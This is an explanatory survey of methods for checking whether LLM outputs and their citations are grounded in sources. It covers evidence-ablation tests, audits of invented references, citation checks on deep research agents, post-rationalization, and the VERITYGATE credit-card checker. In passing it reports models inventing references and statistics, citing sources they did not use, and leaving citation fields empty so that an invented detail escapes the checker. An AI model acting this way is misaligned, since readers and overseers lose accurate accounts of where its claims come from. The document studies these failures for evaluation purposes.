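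Giving a model a worked example does not always improve its accuracy. In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) asked models to identify the type of error in a summary, with and without one worked example. The example raised GPT-4o's balanced accuracy from 60.5 to 64.7 percent, but lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 53.1 to 49.2 percent and GPT-5's from 49.1 to 46.4 percent. Because the effect varied by model, it makes sense to test an example on the chosen model before relying on it.

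#### Several judges

Judges can also vote. If three judges each make a mistake on 20 percent of claims, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong on about 10 percent. In practice the gain is likely to be smaller, because LLMs learn from similar texts and tend to make similar mistakes. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a vote to find evidence. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-32B each picked the sentences that were relevant to a claim, and the researchers kept those that most of the models picked.

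One checker can also filter texts for another. Peisakhovsky and colleagues first had a checker decide whether a summary contained any error, and asked an LLM for details only if the checker found one. Without the filter, the average F1 was 0.60. It fell to 0.54 when the same LLM did both jobs, because the filter let too many faulty summaries through, and was 0.60 when a separate trained classifier did the filtering.

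### Finding and explaining the error

Annotators can locate an error by highlighting the unsupported words, but they can reasonably highlight different words for the same error. In an example from Peisakhovsky and colleagues, police allowed a company to continue operating, but the summary described it as "ordered by the police to cease operations". If an annotator highlights that whole phrase, a reader might think the order came from someone else.

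They therefore had models describe each error in a sentence, such as "The summary refers to Amazon, but the text says it was Philips being investigated." Their test set contains 1,405 news summaries, 1,121 of them with at least one error. GPT-4o judged which of the models' descriptions matched those written by human annotators. On a sample that people had also matched, its matches had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.92, so the scoring seems sound.

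The best result was an F1 of 0.67, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other models tested were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B. All four date from 2024, so current models may do better. The models often raised false alarms by flagging facts that the summary left out, although the instructions asked only about facts it contained. They also often flagged claims that a reader could easily deduce from the source.

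Asking models to list errors also improved the yes-or-no verdict. Counting a summary as faulty if a model listed at least one error gave a higher F1 than asking directly whether the summary was consistent with the source. Models asked directly raised fewer false alarms but missed many more errors, perhaps because they read less closely than when they had to search for every error.

Bai and colleagues trained models to return a fuller report. For each sentence of a summary, their InFi-Checker quotes the evidence, names the type of error, explains it and proposes a correction. It recognizes six types of error, shown here with invented errors based on the source sentence "The administrator restarted the server at 02:40 because an unknown address had made 14 failed logins."

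| Type of error | Altered sentence |
|---|---|
| Predicate | The administrator *replaced* the server at 02:40. |
| Entity | The *owner* restarted the server at 02:40. |
| Circumstance | The administrator restarted the server at *02:31*. |
| Co-reference | An unknown address made 14 failed logins. *It* restarted the server at 02:40. |
| Discourse link | The restart at 02:40 *caused* 14 failed logins. |
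| Extrinsic | The administrator, *who was on leave*, restarted the server at 02:40. |

LLMs created the 15,660 training examples. They wrote a summary of a document, found the evidence for each sentence, planned an error of a chosen type with an explanation, and then wrote the faulty sentence. The original sentence served as the correction. The researchers built a separate test set of 519 examples in the same way and checked them by hand.

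On this test set, two versions of InFi-Checker had balanced accuracies of 90.9 and 92.3 percent, compared with 64.7 percent for GPT-4o, the best of the general models. The largest gaps involved discourse-link errors, which change how statements connect. GPT-4o identified none of these errors when given a worked example, and GPT-5 identified 13 percent, while the trained models identified 87 to 89 percent.

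Much of this lead comes from the similarity between the training data and the test. The same procedure produced the errors in both, and a model gets no credit for detecting an error if it labels the type wrong. When a different LLM wrote the errors, the trained models dropped to about 81 percent, still far above the best general model at 45 percent. On a set of human-annotated summaries where only "error" or "no error" counted, the trained models scored about 77 percent and GPT-5 scored 76.5. The training therefore seems to help mainly with diagnosing errors and much less with detecting them.

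The longer output also makes the diagnosis more accurate. A version trained to return only a label scored 20.6 percent on the main test, compared with 90.9 percent for the same model when it writes the full report. Leaving out only the quoted evidence reduced the score to 69.9 percent.

### Graph alignment as an alternative

Landes, Herur and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Alignment Topology as an Inductive Bias for Grounding Detection*, compare meanings more explicitly. A program turns the source and the answer into graphs, in which points stand for concepts and lines for relations such as who did what. It links similar concepts across the two graphs, and a graph neural network judges the pattern of links. Unsupported content should appear as a region of the answer's graph with few or weak links to the source.

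The method outperformed the automatic checkers it was compared with, including GPT-4o, on four data sets. Two of these contain only 104 and 124 examples, and 15 percent of each was set aside for testing, which left fewer than 20 test examples per set. The researchers also trained a separate model for each data set. It is too early to know whether the method works on unfamiliar sources.

### Judges that answer from memory

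An LLM judge is trained on a large amount of text about the world, so it may approve a claim because it is true, even though the source does not mention it. In the login example, a judge whose training data described a critical flaw in OpenSSH 8.9 might accept the claim about the flaw.

All four models tested by Peisakhovsky and colleagues missed additions of this kind more often than any other error. In one example, an article reports that a Japanese spacecraft landed on an asteroid, and the summary correctly names the asteroid as Ryugu. To test whether the models' own knowledge caused the misses, annotators replaced such details with false ones of the same kind, such as the name of another asteroid. The source mentioned neither version, yet the models caught 88.1 percent of the false details. Because the sample consisted of earlier misses, the models might also have caught some of the true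 details on a second attempt, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a change.

Models can also recall whether a well-known claim turned out to be true. In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) gave Qwen3-14B 2,554 real claims without any evidence, then repeated the test with the names masked. The share of true claims it accepted fell from 42 to 13 percent. Its overall accuracy fell only from 71 to 68 percent, because most of the claims were false and it rejected more of the false ones after masking. Overall accuracy alone can therefore fail to reveal that a model relies heavily on memory. Masking also makes claims vaguer, which could account for some of the drop, but a model whose training ended before the outcomes were known moved in the opposite direction.

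### Removing the evidence

A more direct test is to remove the evidence and see whether the verdict changes. Deng and colleagues call their version Fact-Ablated Evaluation. The judge receives a claim and a numbered list of sentences, answers "support", "refute" or "not enough information", and lists the sentences it relied on. A program deletes those sentences and runs the judge again, four times in all. A judge that depends on the evidence should switch to "not enough information" once those sentences are gone.

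The researchers measure how much accuracy survives. If *a₀* is the accuracy with the full document and *aᵣ* the accuracy after *r* removals, the share that survives is

gᵣ = aᵣ / a₀

Here *aᵣ* still counts the original "support" or "refute" label as correct after the evidence is removed, so its ideal value is zero. The table gives results for FEVER, a collection of claims that people wrote and checked against Wikipedia.

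| Model | Accuracy with full document (%) | Share surviving one removal (%) | Share surviving four removals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2 | 45 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8 | 25 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83.2 | 33 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1 | 56 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2 | 89 | 89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, REAL training | 95.7 | 1 | 0 |

The untrained models kept between a quarter and just over half of their accuracy after the first removal. Results were broadly similar on three other data sets, which cover scientific papers (SciFact), climate claims (Climate-FEVER) and COVID-19 (Check-COVID). But after four removals, the models kept less than 8 percent of their accuracy on those data sets, except for Llama on Climate-FEVER, which kept 27 percent.

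A judge may keep its verdict after the deletion for reasons other than memory. The document may contain another sentence that supports the claim, in which case the judge is right to keep its verdict. The judge may also have listed the wrong sentences, so the program deleted irrelevant text and left the real evidence in place. Only 56 percent of the sentences that Llama listed on FEVER matched the annotators' evidence. The results after four removals are therefore better evidence of reliance on memory than those after one, but some supporting text may remain even then. The models are also small or from earlier generations, and the strongest current ones might behave differently.

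#### Training with missing evidence

Deng and colleagues propose a training method called Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning (REAL). Each claim appears twice in training. With the full document, the model must return the correct verdict and evidence. With the evidence removed, it must return "not enough information" and cite nothing. Training minimizes the sum of two penalties:

loss = −log P(correct verdict and evidence | claim, full document) − log P("not enough information", no evidence | claim, document without the evidence)

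If some of the evidence remained in the shortened document, the second part would train the model to reject a supported claim. The vote among three LLMs reduces this risk by finding evidence that the original annotators had not marked.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on FEVER alone. After one removal, it kept less than 1 percent of its accuracy on FEVER and 4 to 8 percent on the other data sets. Ordinary fine-tuning had the opposite effect, as the table shows. It produced the most accurate model with full documents, but that model almost never changed its verdict when the evidence was removed. This may be because the researchers had excluded claims labeled "not enough information", so ordinary fine-tuning never showed the model a case where it should give that answer.

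REAL can reduce accuracy. On Climate-FEVER, the REAL model gave the correct verdict for 74.9 percent of claims with the full evidence, compared with 84.5 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. Some of the correct verdicts that REAL lost may have come from memory. Because "not enough information" claims were excluded, the training and the test both start with documents that contained evidence and remove sentences from them. Neither shows how the model treats a document that never contained any evidence.

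An operator can apply the same idea to an existing checker without training anything. One test is to delete the passages the checker cites and ask it again. If the verdict doesn't change, the operator should look for supporting evidence in the remaining text before concluding that the checker relied on memory. Another test is to take a claim with a true detail that the source doesn't mention and replace that detail with a false one that the source doesn't mention either. If the checker accepts the true detail and rejects the false one, it is probably using knowledge from outside the source.

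## How are citations checked?

Checking a citation requires finding the source as well as comparing the claim with a passage, because the source may be unavailable or may never have existed. The table lists five tests, from easiest to hardest.

| Test | Example of a failure | Usual method |
|---|---|---|
| The cited work exists | The model invented the title | Search for the title in databases |
| A reader can open it | The link is dead | Request the page |
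| It is on the topic | The page is about a different company | Ask an LLM judge |
| It supports the statement | The page is about the right company but lacks the figure | Use an entailment classifier or an LLM judge |
| The model relied on it | The model wrote from memory and added the citation afterwards | Change the sources and see how the output changes |

Groundedness depends on whether the cited source supports the statement. The reliance test checks whether the model used the source to produce the statement, and a citation can fail it even if the source fully supports the statement.

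### Citation recall and precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) defined the usual measures of citation support as part of a benchmark called ALCE. The benchmark treats each sentence as one statement and uses an entailment classifier to decide whether the cited passages support it.

*Citation recall* is the share of statements that their citations fully support. A statement scores 1 if it has at least one citation and the cited passages, read together, entail it. Otherwise it scores 0.

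*Citation precision* is the share of citations that help to support their statement. A citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not "irrelevant". It is irrelevant if both of these conditions hold:

- The cited passage does not entail the statement by itself.
- The statement's other citations entail it without this one.

Suppose the statement "The 02:31 login came from Norway" cites two passages, A and B. The table gives the scores for four invented pairs of passages.

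| Passage A | Passage B | Recall | Precision of A | Precision of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 02:31 login came from a Fjordnett address | All Fjordnett addresses are in Norway | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The 02:31 login came from Norway | All Fjordnett addresses are in Norway | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The 02:31 login came from Norway | The 02:31 login came from Oslo, Norway | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The 02:31 login came from a Fjordnett address | Fjordnett sells internet access | 0 | 0 | 0 |

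A response with one statement of each kind would have a recall of 75 percent and a precision of 62.5 percent (5 of 8 citations). The rule accepts two passages that each support the statement on their own, because human writers often cite several sources for an important claim. A passage that supports only part of a statement can score 0. In the last row, passage A establishes whose address it was but scores 0 because the statement as a whole is not supported. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method overlooks partial support.

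A system can score well on both citation recall and citation precision without being useful. Gao and colleagues found that copying the top search result and citing it gives nearly perfect scores, so they also measure whether the answer is fluent and correct. In their main test, ChatGPT answered questions using five Wikipedia passages and scored 73.6 percent on recall and 72.5 percent on precision. When it wrote four answers to each question and a program kept the one with the highest recall, the scores rose to 84.8 and 81.6 percent. Using recall both to select answers and to grade them inflates the result, but human raters also found the citations better.

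### Invented references

Academic papers are a good place to look for invented references because large databases list most real ones. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint archives (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, a library of published biomedical papers. The audit checked only whether the title of each cited work exists:

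1. A program searched for each title in an index built from two academic databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It found 95.1 percent of them.
2. GPT-4o-mini removed references to non-academic sources, which left 2.33 percent unmatched.
3. The program extracted the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeated the search. This left 1.54 percent.
4. The researchers looked up the rest on Google Scholar. They accepted a title if it had a clear match or if several papers cited it.

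Some of the remaining references were real works that the databases lacked or the program had misread. Such failures also occurred before LLMs, at a fairly stable rate until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues therefore treated the earlier rate as a baseline and attributed the rise above it to LLMs, without labeling individual references as invented.

By August 2025, the excess was 0.21 percent of references on bioRxiv, 0.27 percent in PubMed Central, 0.39 percent on arXiv and 1.91 percent on SSRN. If those trends continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. The researchers consider this estimate conservative because a reference with a real title passes the check even if its other details are false. The method assumes that ordinary errors stayed at their old rate. Fields with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more invented references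 (a correlation of 0.44), which supports the explanation that AI use caused the excess.

An audit without a baseline can be badly wrong. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) corrected an earlier version of the study, which had reported that 17 percent of citations in 50 survey papers led to no work that could be found. Most of those failures came from the program that extracted citations from PDF files. A new audit of the papers' original bibliographies found 13 invented references among 9,012, or 0.14 percent. Nine of the 13 were "chimeric", mixing real and false details, and an automatic comparison of author names flagged only two of those nine.

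Flagged references need human review. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, conservative manual checks confirmed only 30 of 464 flagged references as invented.

Another large audit, published in *The Lancet*, also found a steep rise in invented references, but its figures are much lower. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that the audit found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 biomedical papers. The share of papers affected rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of papers with at least one invented reference had risen by 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the collection. The *Lancet* figures may be lower because that audit checked references that had a DOI or PubMed ID, the standard identifiers for papers, which an invented reference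 may lack.

Peer review does not reliably remove invented references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examines 100 that the company GPTZero found in 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Three to five reviewers had read each paper. Zhao and colleagues also checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3 percent of the invented references were still there.

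The databases are also becoming less dependable for this test. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for publications that don't exist, listed only because other papers cite them. The last step of their check would accept an invented title once several papers had copied it.

### Working links and supported facts

Deep research agents search the web many times and then write a long report with citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as deep research agents on 130 research questions. A parser turned each report into a tree of headings, sentences and links, and paired each sentence with its citations. If a citation came at the end of a passage, the parser also applied it to any uncited sentences before it in that passage.

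Each pair then went through three tests. The first was whether the page opened. In the second, an LLM judged whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence. In the third, an LLM judged whether the page supported the sentence, and the sentence failed if the page contradicted its facts, omitted them or left them uncertain. The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | Link works (%) | Page on topic (%) | Facts supported (%) |
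|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8 | 60.6 | 34.3 |
| OSS-120B | 83.9 | 68.7 | 24.4 |

For 12 of the 14 models, more than 94 percent of links worked, but the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 24 to 77 percent. A reader who only clicks the links and glances at the pages would miss most of the unsupported claims. A dead link is also weak evidence that the model invented the source, because the test counts a link as dead if the page is behind a paywall, blocks automated access or times out.

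The sample may be smaller than 130 questions per model. The paper gives the share of questions for which each model produced a report with valid citations, and all 14 shares are multiples of one-thirtieth, such as 83.3 and 16.7 percent. This suggests each model's results come from 30 questions. If so, Pixtral Large, the weakest model on this measure, was judged on only about five reports.

Two features of the design could make support look lower than it is. The parser may wrongly attach a citation to earlier sentences. The judge also checks each citation separately, whereas ALCE checks a statement's citations together. The claim about Norway needs both Fjordnett passages, so it has full citation recall in ALCE, but both citations would fail here.

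#### How much of the page did the judge see?

The relevance judge was given at most 5,000 characters of each page, or roughly 800 words. If the support judge had the same limit, it would have counted a fact further down the page as absent.

Onweller and colleagues state the limit on page text only for the relevance judge. Their pseudocode passes the same text to both judges, but the relevance test could shorten it internally, so the support judge may or may not have seen the full page. A limit on the support judge would produce the high relevance and low support that the study found, because the opening of a page usually reveals its topic but not every detail.

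The limit probably couldn't explain all of the results. The same judge passed 77 percent of Claude Opus 4.5's facts and 39 percent of GPT-5 Mini's. A limit could cause that gap only if the models cited different kinds of pages or took facts from different parts of the pages. Rechecking a sample of the rejected facts against full pages would show how much the limit matters.

The support rate also depends on how strict the judge is. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers compared eight LLM judges on 1,248 decisions about citations that humans had reviewed. They warn that F1 doesn't show whether a judge's errors are too strict or too lenient. A strict judge and a lenient one can have the same F1 and produce very different support rates.

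#### More searches, less support

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls, which are the agent's requests to search or read the web.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, facts supported (%) | Claude Opus 4.6, facts supported (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 69.2 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 70 | 35.5 | 61.7 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

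Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 points for Claude Opus 4.6, while the scores for links and relevance stayed above 92 percent. The researchers attribute this to information overload, in which a model that has read many pages mixes up their facts. The direction is consistent, but the exact figures are uncertain because the paper doesn't give the number of citations at each depth, and a report based on two tool calls probably has few. Longer searches may also lead to more statements that combine several pages, which the test rejects if no single page supports the whole statement.

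Another possible cause is that agents often see only a short extract from each source. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) tested this with a small model that wrote research summaries from academic papers. When the model saw 1,500 characters of each paper instead of 400, the share of cited claims that were supported rose from 45 to 58 percent. Giving the model the papers that human experts had cited, instead of its own search results, made no difference at 1,500 characters. The experiment varied how much text the writer saw, not how much the judge saw, so it doesn't resolve the question about the 5,000-character limit.

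### Which agent made the error?

Many deep research systems consist of several agents. Searchers collect pages, researchers write notes with citations, and an orchestrator turns the notes into the final report. Any of these agents can introduce an error in a fact or its citation. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces errors to their origin by comparing each agent's output with the material it received.

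They distinguish four errors. In this invented example, an orchestrator receives three notes: "The 02:31 login came from a Fjordnett address (source 1)", "All Fjordnett addresses are in Norway (source 2)" and "The server runs OpenSSH 8.9", which has no source.

| Error | Sentence in the report | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The 02:31 login came from Sweden (source 1) | The notes do not support it |
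| Uncited input reliance | The server runs OpenSSH 8.9 (source 1) | The note it relies on has no source |
| Uncited output | The 02:31 login came from a Fjordnett address | The sentence drops the citation |
| Insufficient citations | The 02:31 login came from Norway (source 1) | The sentence also needs source 2 |

An LLM judge first finds the text in the agent's input that supports a sentence. If the support is missing or incomplete, the error is a hallucination. The judge then discards any supporting text without a citation and checks whether the rest is still enough. Finally, it keeps only the text whose sources the sentence cites, and checks again.

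The method traces an error in the final report backwards, starting with the agent that wrote it. If that agent made an error, the search stops. Otherwise, the search moves to the agent that supplied the supporting text and repeats the check. Hirsch and colleagues applied the method to three open-source systems, using 20 research tasks.

| System | Citation recall (%) | Errors that began with the orchestrator (%) | Errors that were hallucinations (%) |
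|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia AI-Q | 58.7 | 84.7 | about 31 |
| MS-Agent | 28.5 | 52.6 | about 11 |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1 | 100.0 | 95 |

Low citation recall means different things in different systems. Most of the errors in AI-Q and MS-Agent were citation errors in statements that the agent's input supported. MS-Agent, for example, sometimes cited its own internal notes instead of the web pages behind them. TrajectoryKit, which ran on a smaller model, often attached an invented statistic to a source that did not contain it. A developer could fix many of the citation errors by restoring the right source, but would have to remove the invented statistics.

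The orchestrator received 84.7 percent of the blame in AI-Q, even though the researcher agents were less reliable. They made mistakes in 70.8 percent of the sampled sentences, compared with 30.9 percent for the orchestrator. The orchestrator's share is higher partly because many of the researchers' sentences never reach the report, and partly because the order of the search assigns it the blame whenever both agents mishandled the same statement.

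Agents made fewer mistakes when they worked from one document at a time. Only 3.8 percent of the extracts that AI-Q's searchers copied from single pages had problems, compared with 62 percent of the sentences in their summaries of several pages. Because of this result, Hirsch and colleagues replaced the researchers' notes in AI-Q with extracts from the cited pages. In a separate change, they instructed the orchestrator not to use uncited information. Each change raised citation recall by about 5 percentage points, from 64.5 percent on a larger set of 50 tasks, without lowering the quality of the reports. The standard errors were 3 to 4 points, so the gains could be partly due to chance.

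In a sample of 50 sentences, the automatic method assigned the same label as human annotators 76 percent of the time. That is good enough to identify a system's common errors, but not to rely on the label for any single sentence.

### Citations added after the fact

A model can answer a question from memory and then look for a passage to cite. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this *post-rationalization*. Suppose a model already knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany and receives a document that mentions this. The model will cite the document whether or not it used it, so the answer looks the same either way. The paper calls a citation "faithful" only if the document both supports the statement and influenced it. This is stricter than using "faithful" to mean "grounded".

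Post-rationalization does not necessarily make a text ungrounded, because a reader can still verify a statement if the cited document supports it. However, a model writing from memory may produce details that no available source contains. Gao and colleagues tested an extreme case, in which ChatGPT answered without any passages and a program then cited the closest match for each statement. These answers contained nearly as many of the expected facts as answers written from passages (38.3 compared with 40.4 percent). But their citation recall was 26.7 percent, compared with 73.6 percent for the others. The program chose passages by similarity without checking whether they supported the statements, so a better search might have raised recall somewhat.

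#### Planting words in another passage

Models that read the passages first may still add citations by matching words. Wallat and colleagues tested this by copying a short phrase from a model's answer into a document that did not support the answer, then asking the question again. Command R+, a model designed to answer from documents, cited 12 percent of the altered documents that were chosen at random and 57 percent of those it had previously marked as relevant but not cited. These figures cover only cases where the phrase reappeared in the new answer, and they come from one model and one set of questions.

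*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still available.

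They also added a control, which is the rate at which the model cites the same passage without the planted words:

effect of planting = P(cites the passage, words planted) − P(cites the passage, no words planted)

For relevant passages that the first answer had not cited, the control rate is zero. The effect was 9 to 15 percent on three Wikipedia-based question sets and 3 percent on a set based on other web pages. Leaving out the control can make the effect look much stronger than it is. When the researchers planted words in 69 passages that the answer already cited for another sentence, the model cited 58 of them somewhere in its new answer, but it cited all 69 without the planted words.

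These rates are far below the 57 percent for Command R+. Khan and Bhuyan also counted answers in which the phrase did not reappear, which lowers their rates. But phrases reappeared in at least 60 percent of answers even when nothing was planted, so excluding the other answers would raise 14 percent to at most about 23 percent. The rest of the gap probably comes from the different models and phrases.

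What the test measures is also debatable. After the planting, the passage contains some of the answer's words, so a model that cites it may be following the instruction to answer only from the passages. The test is good evidence that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but weaker evidence that the original answer came from memory.

Training a model to find correct answers did not solve the problem. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other groups had trained from the same Qwen model, with rewards based mainly on the final answer and never on whether the citation was right. None moved its citations significantly less often than the original model, and one moved them slightly more often on one set of questions. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 7 percentage points or more, and the agents could not run their own searches.

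#### Removing one document at a time

A different test removes each document in turn and measures how much the model's answer changes. For a yes-or-no question, the influence of document *d* is

influence(d) = | P(yes | all documents except d) − P(yes | all documents) |

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) compares this measure with the model's own account. Llama 3.1 70B was asked which document's removal would change its decision the most. It was right on 26 percent of 200 questions, while guessing among five documents would be right 20 percent of the time. A model's statement about which source it used is therefore poor evidence of what influenced it.

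As with the similar test for LLM judges, removing a document may not change the model's output if another document contains the same fact or the model can supply it from memory. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that inputs and outputs alone cannot establish whether a model used a source, and that researchers have to examine the model's internal computation.

### Is the source credible?

A citation can pass every test described so far and still point to an unreliable source. *DeepFact* (2026) points out that a cited source may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked, so experts may disagree with a claim even when the source supports it.

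In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) asked four assistants about 100 claims that fact-checkers had examined. Some prompts came from a user who wanted to verify the claim and others from a user who already believed it. They rated each cited website using Media Bias/Fact Check, a service that covers about 8,000 sites, along with their own categories for government sites, research and other sources. They left unrated sites out of the percentages.

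| Assistant | Credible sources (%) | Non-credible sources (%) | Sources per chat | Chats citing a disinformation site (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.3 | 0.7 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0 | 1.1 | 8 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 75.2 | 2.3 | 14 | 14 |
| GPT-5 | 71.4 | 2.0 | 20 | 15 |

Only a small share of the sources were clearly unreliable, because most of those that were not credible had a mixed rating. But assistants that cite many sources are more likely to include a bad one, and about one in seven chats with GPT-4o or GPT-5 cited a disinformation site. The problem was worst for claims about the war between Russia and Ukraine, where the assistants cited about 130 disinformation sources. Around three-quarters of these had ties to Russian propaganda outlets.

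The user's attitude made little difference. Reasoning seemed to matter more, since 85.8 percent of GPT-5's sources were credible in its "thinking" mode, compared with 69.8 percent without it. An assistant may cite a false story to refute it, so a citation to an unreliable site isn't always a mistake. The ratings also apply to whole websites, so they don't measure whether the cited page is accurate.

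## How are claims about tables, databases and logs checked?

Tables, databases and logs store information in labeled fields, so a program can check many claims about them exactly. It can look up a name, a date or an identifier, and it can recompute a total. Checking a citation usually takes a judgment about what a passage means, but a program can check a claim that there were 14 failed logins by counting them. The hard part is working out which field or calculation a claim refers to. If the program picks the wrong one, its result won't show whether the claim is true.

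### Looking up values

*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes simple checks for data that a model has extracted from business documents. A program searches the original document for each value and checks whether it appears near the right label. It also tests whether the values are consistent with each other. For example, the items on an invoice should add up to the stated total, and the invoice date should come before the due date. These checks don't use a language model, so they avoid an LLM judge's tendency to accept plausible but invented values.

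An LLM can still help when labels vary. PROVE, a system for checking tables in clinical trial reports, can use an LLM to match the wording in a table to the concepts used in its programmed rules. It then applies those rules to check whether the numbers are right. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (2026) recommends dividing the work this way because only the matching requires flexibility.

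### VERITYGATE's four tests

*VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) applies exact checks to explanations of credit card recommendations. An optimization program chooses one to three cards to suit a person's spending, and an LLM explains the choice. The source data is the program's output, typically 14 to 22 evidence records, each with an identifier and a type. For example, a "fee break-even" record gives a card's annual fee and its break-even point.

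The LLM writes each claim as a sentence and fills in a form with the claim's type, the records it cites, and the names and numbers it uses. The checker applies four tests to the form:

1. The record test asks whether every cited record exists.
2. The name test asks whether every card, spending category and currency is on a list taken from the program's output.
3. The number test asks whether every number matches one in the records, character for character. The numbers 0 to 3 are always allowed.
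4. The type test asks whether the claim cites the right kind of record. A claim that a card is worth its fee must cite a fee break-even record, and a comparison of cards must cite a record that names the best card in a category.

A claim reaches the user only if it passes all four tests. In one example, a model's claim that a card beats Amex Gold for dining by $691.60 fails the name test because Amex Gold is not on the list. The tests take about 9 microseconds for an explanation with 14 claims, which adds almost nothing to the LLM's running time.

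#### Results and repair

Gupta used 50 artificial spending profiles, three goals and three models, for a total of 450 combinations. For each combination, the model wrote one explanation using all the records and the lists of allowed names and numbers, and a second using only the chosen cards and some overall totals. In a separate run, the checker sent failed claims back with error messages, and the model had one chance to repair them.

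| Model and input | Claims passing, no repair (%) | Claims passing, one repair (%) | Passing claims per explanation, no repair | Passing claims per explanation, one repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, all records | 19.7 | 28.0 | 1.60 | 1.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini, totals only | 26.1 | 25.6 | 1.29 | 1.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, all records | 40.1 | 41.3 | 4.29 | 3.58 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, totals only | 21.6 | 22.0 | 0.99 | 1.02 |
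| Claude Sonnet 4.6, all records | 52.1 | 54.3 | 7.15 | 6.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, totals only | 43.2 | 41.6 | 2.36 | 2.21 |

Without repair, a larger share of GPT-4o-mini's claims passed when it had less information. It wrote shorter explanations with fewer names and numbers to get wrong, so the user also received fewer verified claims. Because the share can rise when a model writes less, as FActScore can, Gupta also reports the number of passing claims.

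Repair clearly helped only GPT-4o-mini. Sonnet's share rose by 2 points, but its explanations contained about half a claim less on average. Llama's explanations lost 0.7 claims on average, without a significant gain in the share. A second round of repair for Sonnet made no clear difference.

#### Why the type test rejected so many claims

After one repair, the type test accounted for nearly all the remaining failures. Among claims written from the full records, it rejected 97.0 percent of GPT-4o-mini's failing claims, 98.7 percent of Llama's and all 841 of Sonnet's. Only one of the Sonnet claims also failed another test.

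Rejected claims usually cited a real record of the wrong kind. In a small rerun that logged the citations, 138 of 139 rejected claims cited at least one record. Most of the rejected claims about fees cited a record naming the best card in a category. The prompt showed the type of each record but didn't list which type each kind of claim required. The error messages included that rule, yet most of the failures remained after repair.

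Three people reviewed 25 of these rejections, and the majority agreed with the checker on 22. One reviewer was more lenient and accepted a record of final totals as support for a comparison. Most of the rejections therefore seem to be real citation errors. But a claim with the wrong citation can still be correct, so Sonnet's failure rate of 47.9 percent before repair is not a hallucination rate, as Gupta also stresses.

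#### What the tests miss

The same raters also judged whether 25 claims that the checker had accepted, or had rejected on the record, name or number tests, used only names and numbers from the evidence. Their majority verdict matched the checker's on only half of the claims. All three raters accepted four claims that the checker had rejected, mainly because the form gave a number as 2400.0 and the record gave it as 2400.00. Comparing numerical values instead of characters would fix this.

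In one case, by contrast, the checker missed an invented detail. The sentence mentioned "general purchases", which was not on the list of names, but the model had left the citation fields empty. The checker reads only the form, so it had nothing to test. This points to a more serious problem, because a model can get an invented detail past the checker by not declaring it.

The number test also compares each number with all the records, not just those about the card in question, so a claim that credits one card with another card's earnings could pass. The login summary's claim that the address with the failed logins logged in at 02:31 could also pass, because the values are real even though the claim connects them wrongly.

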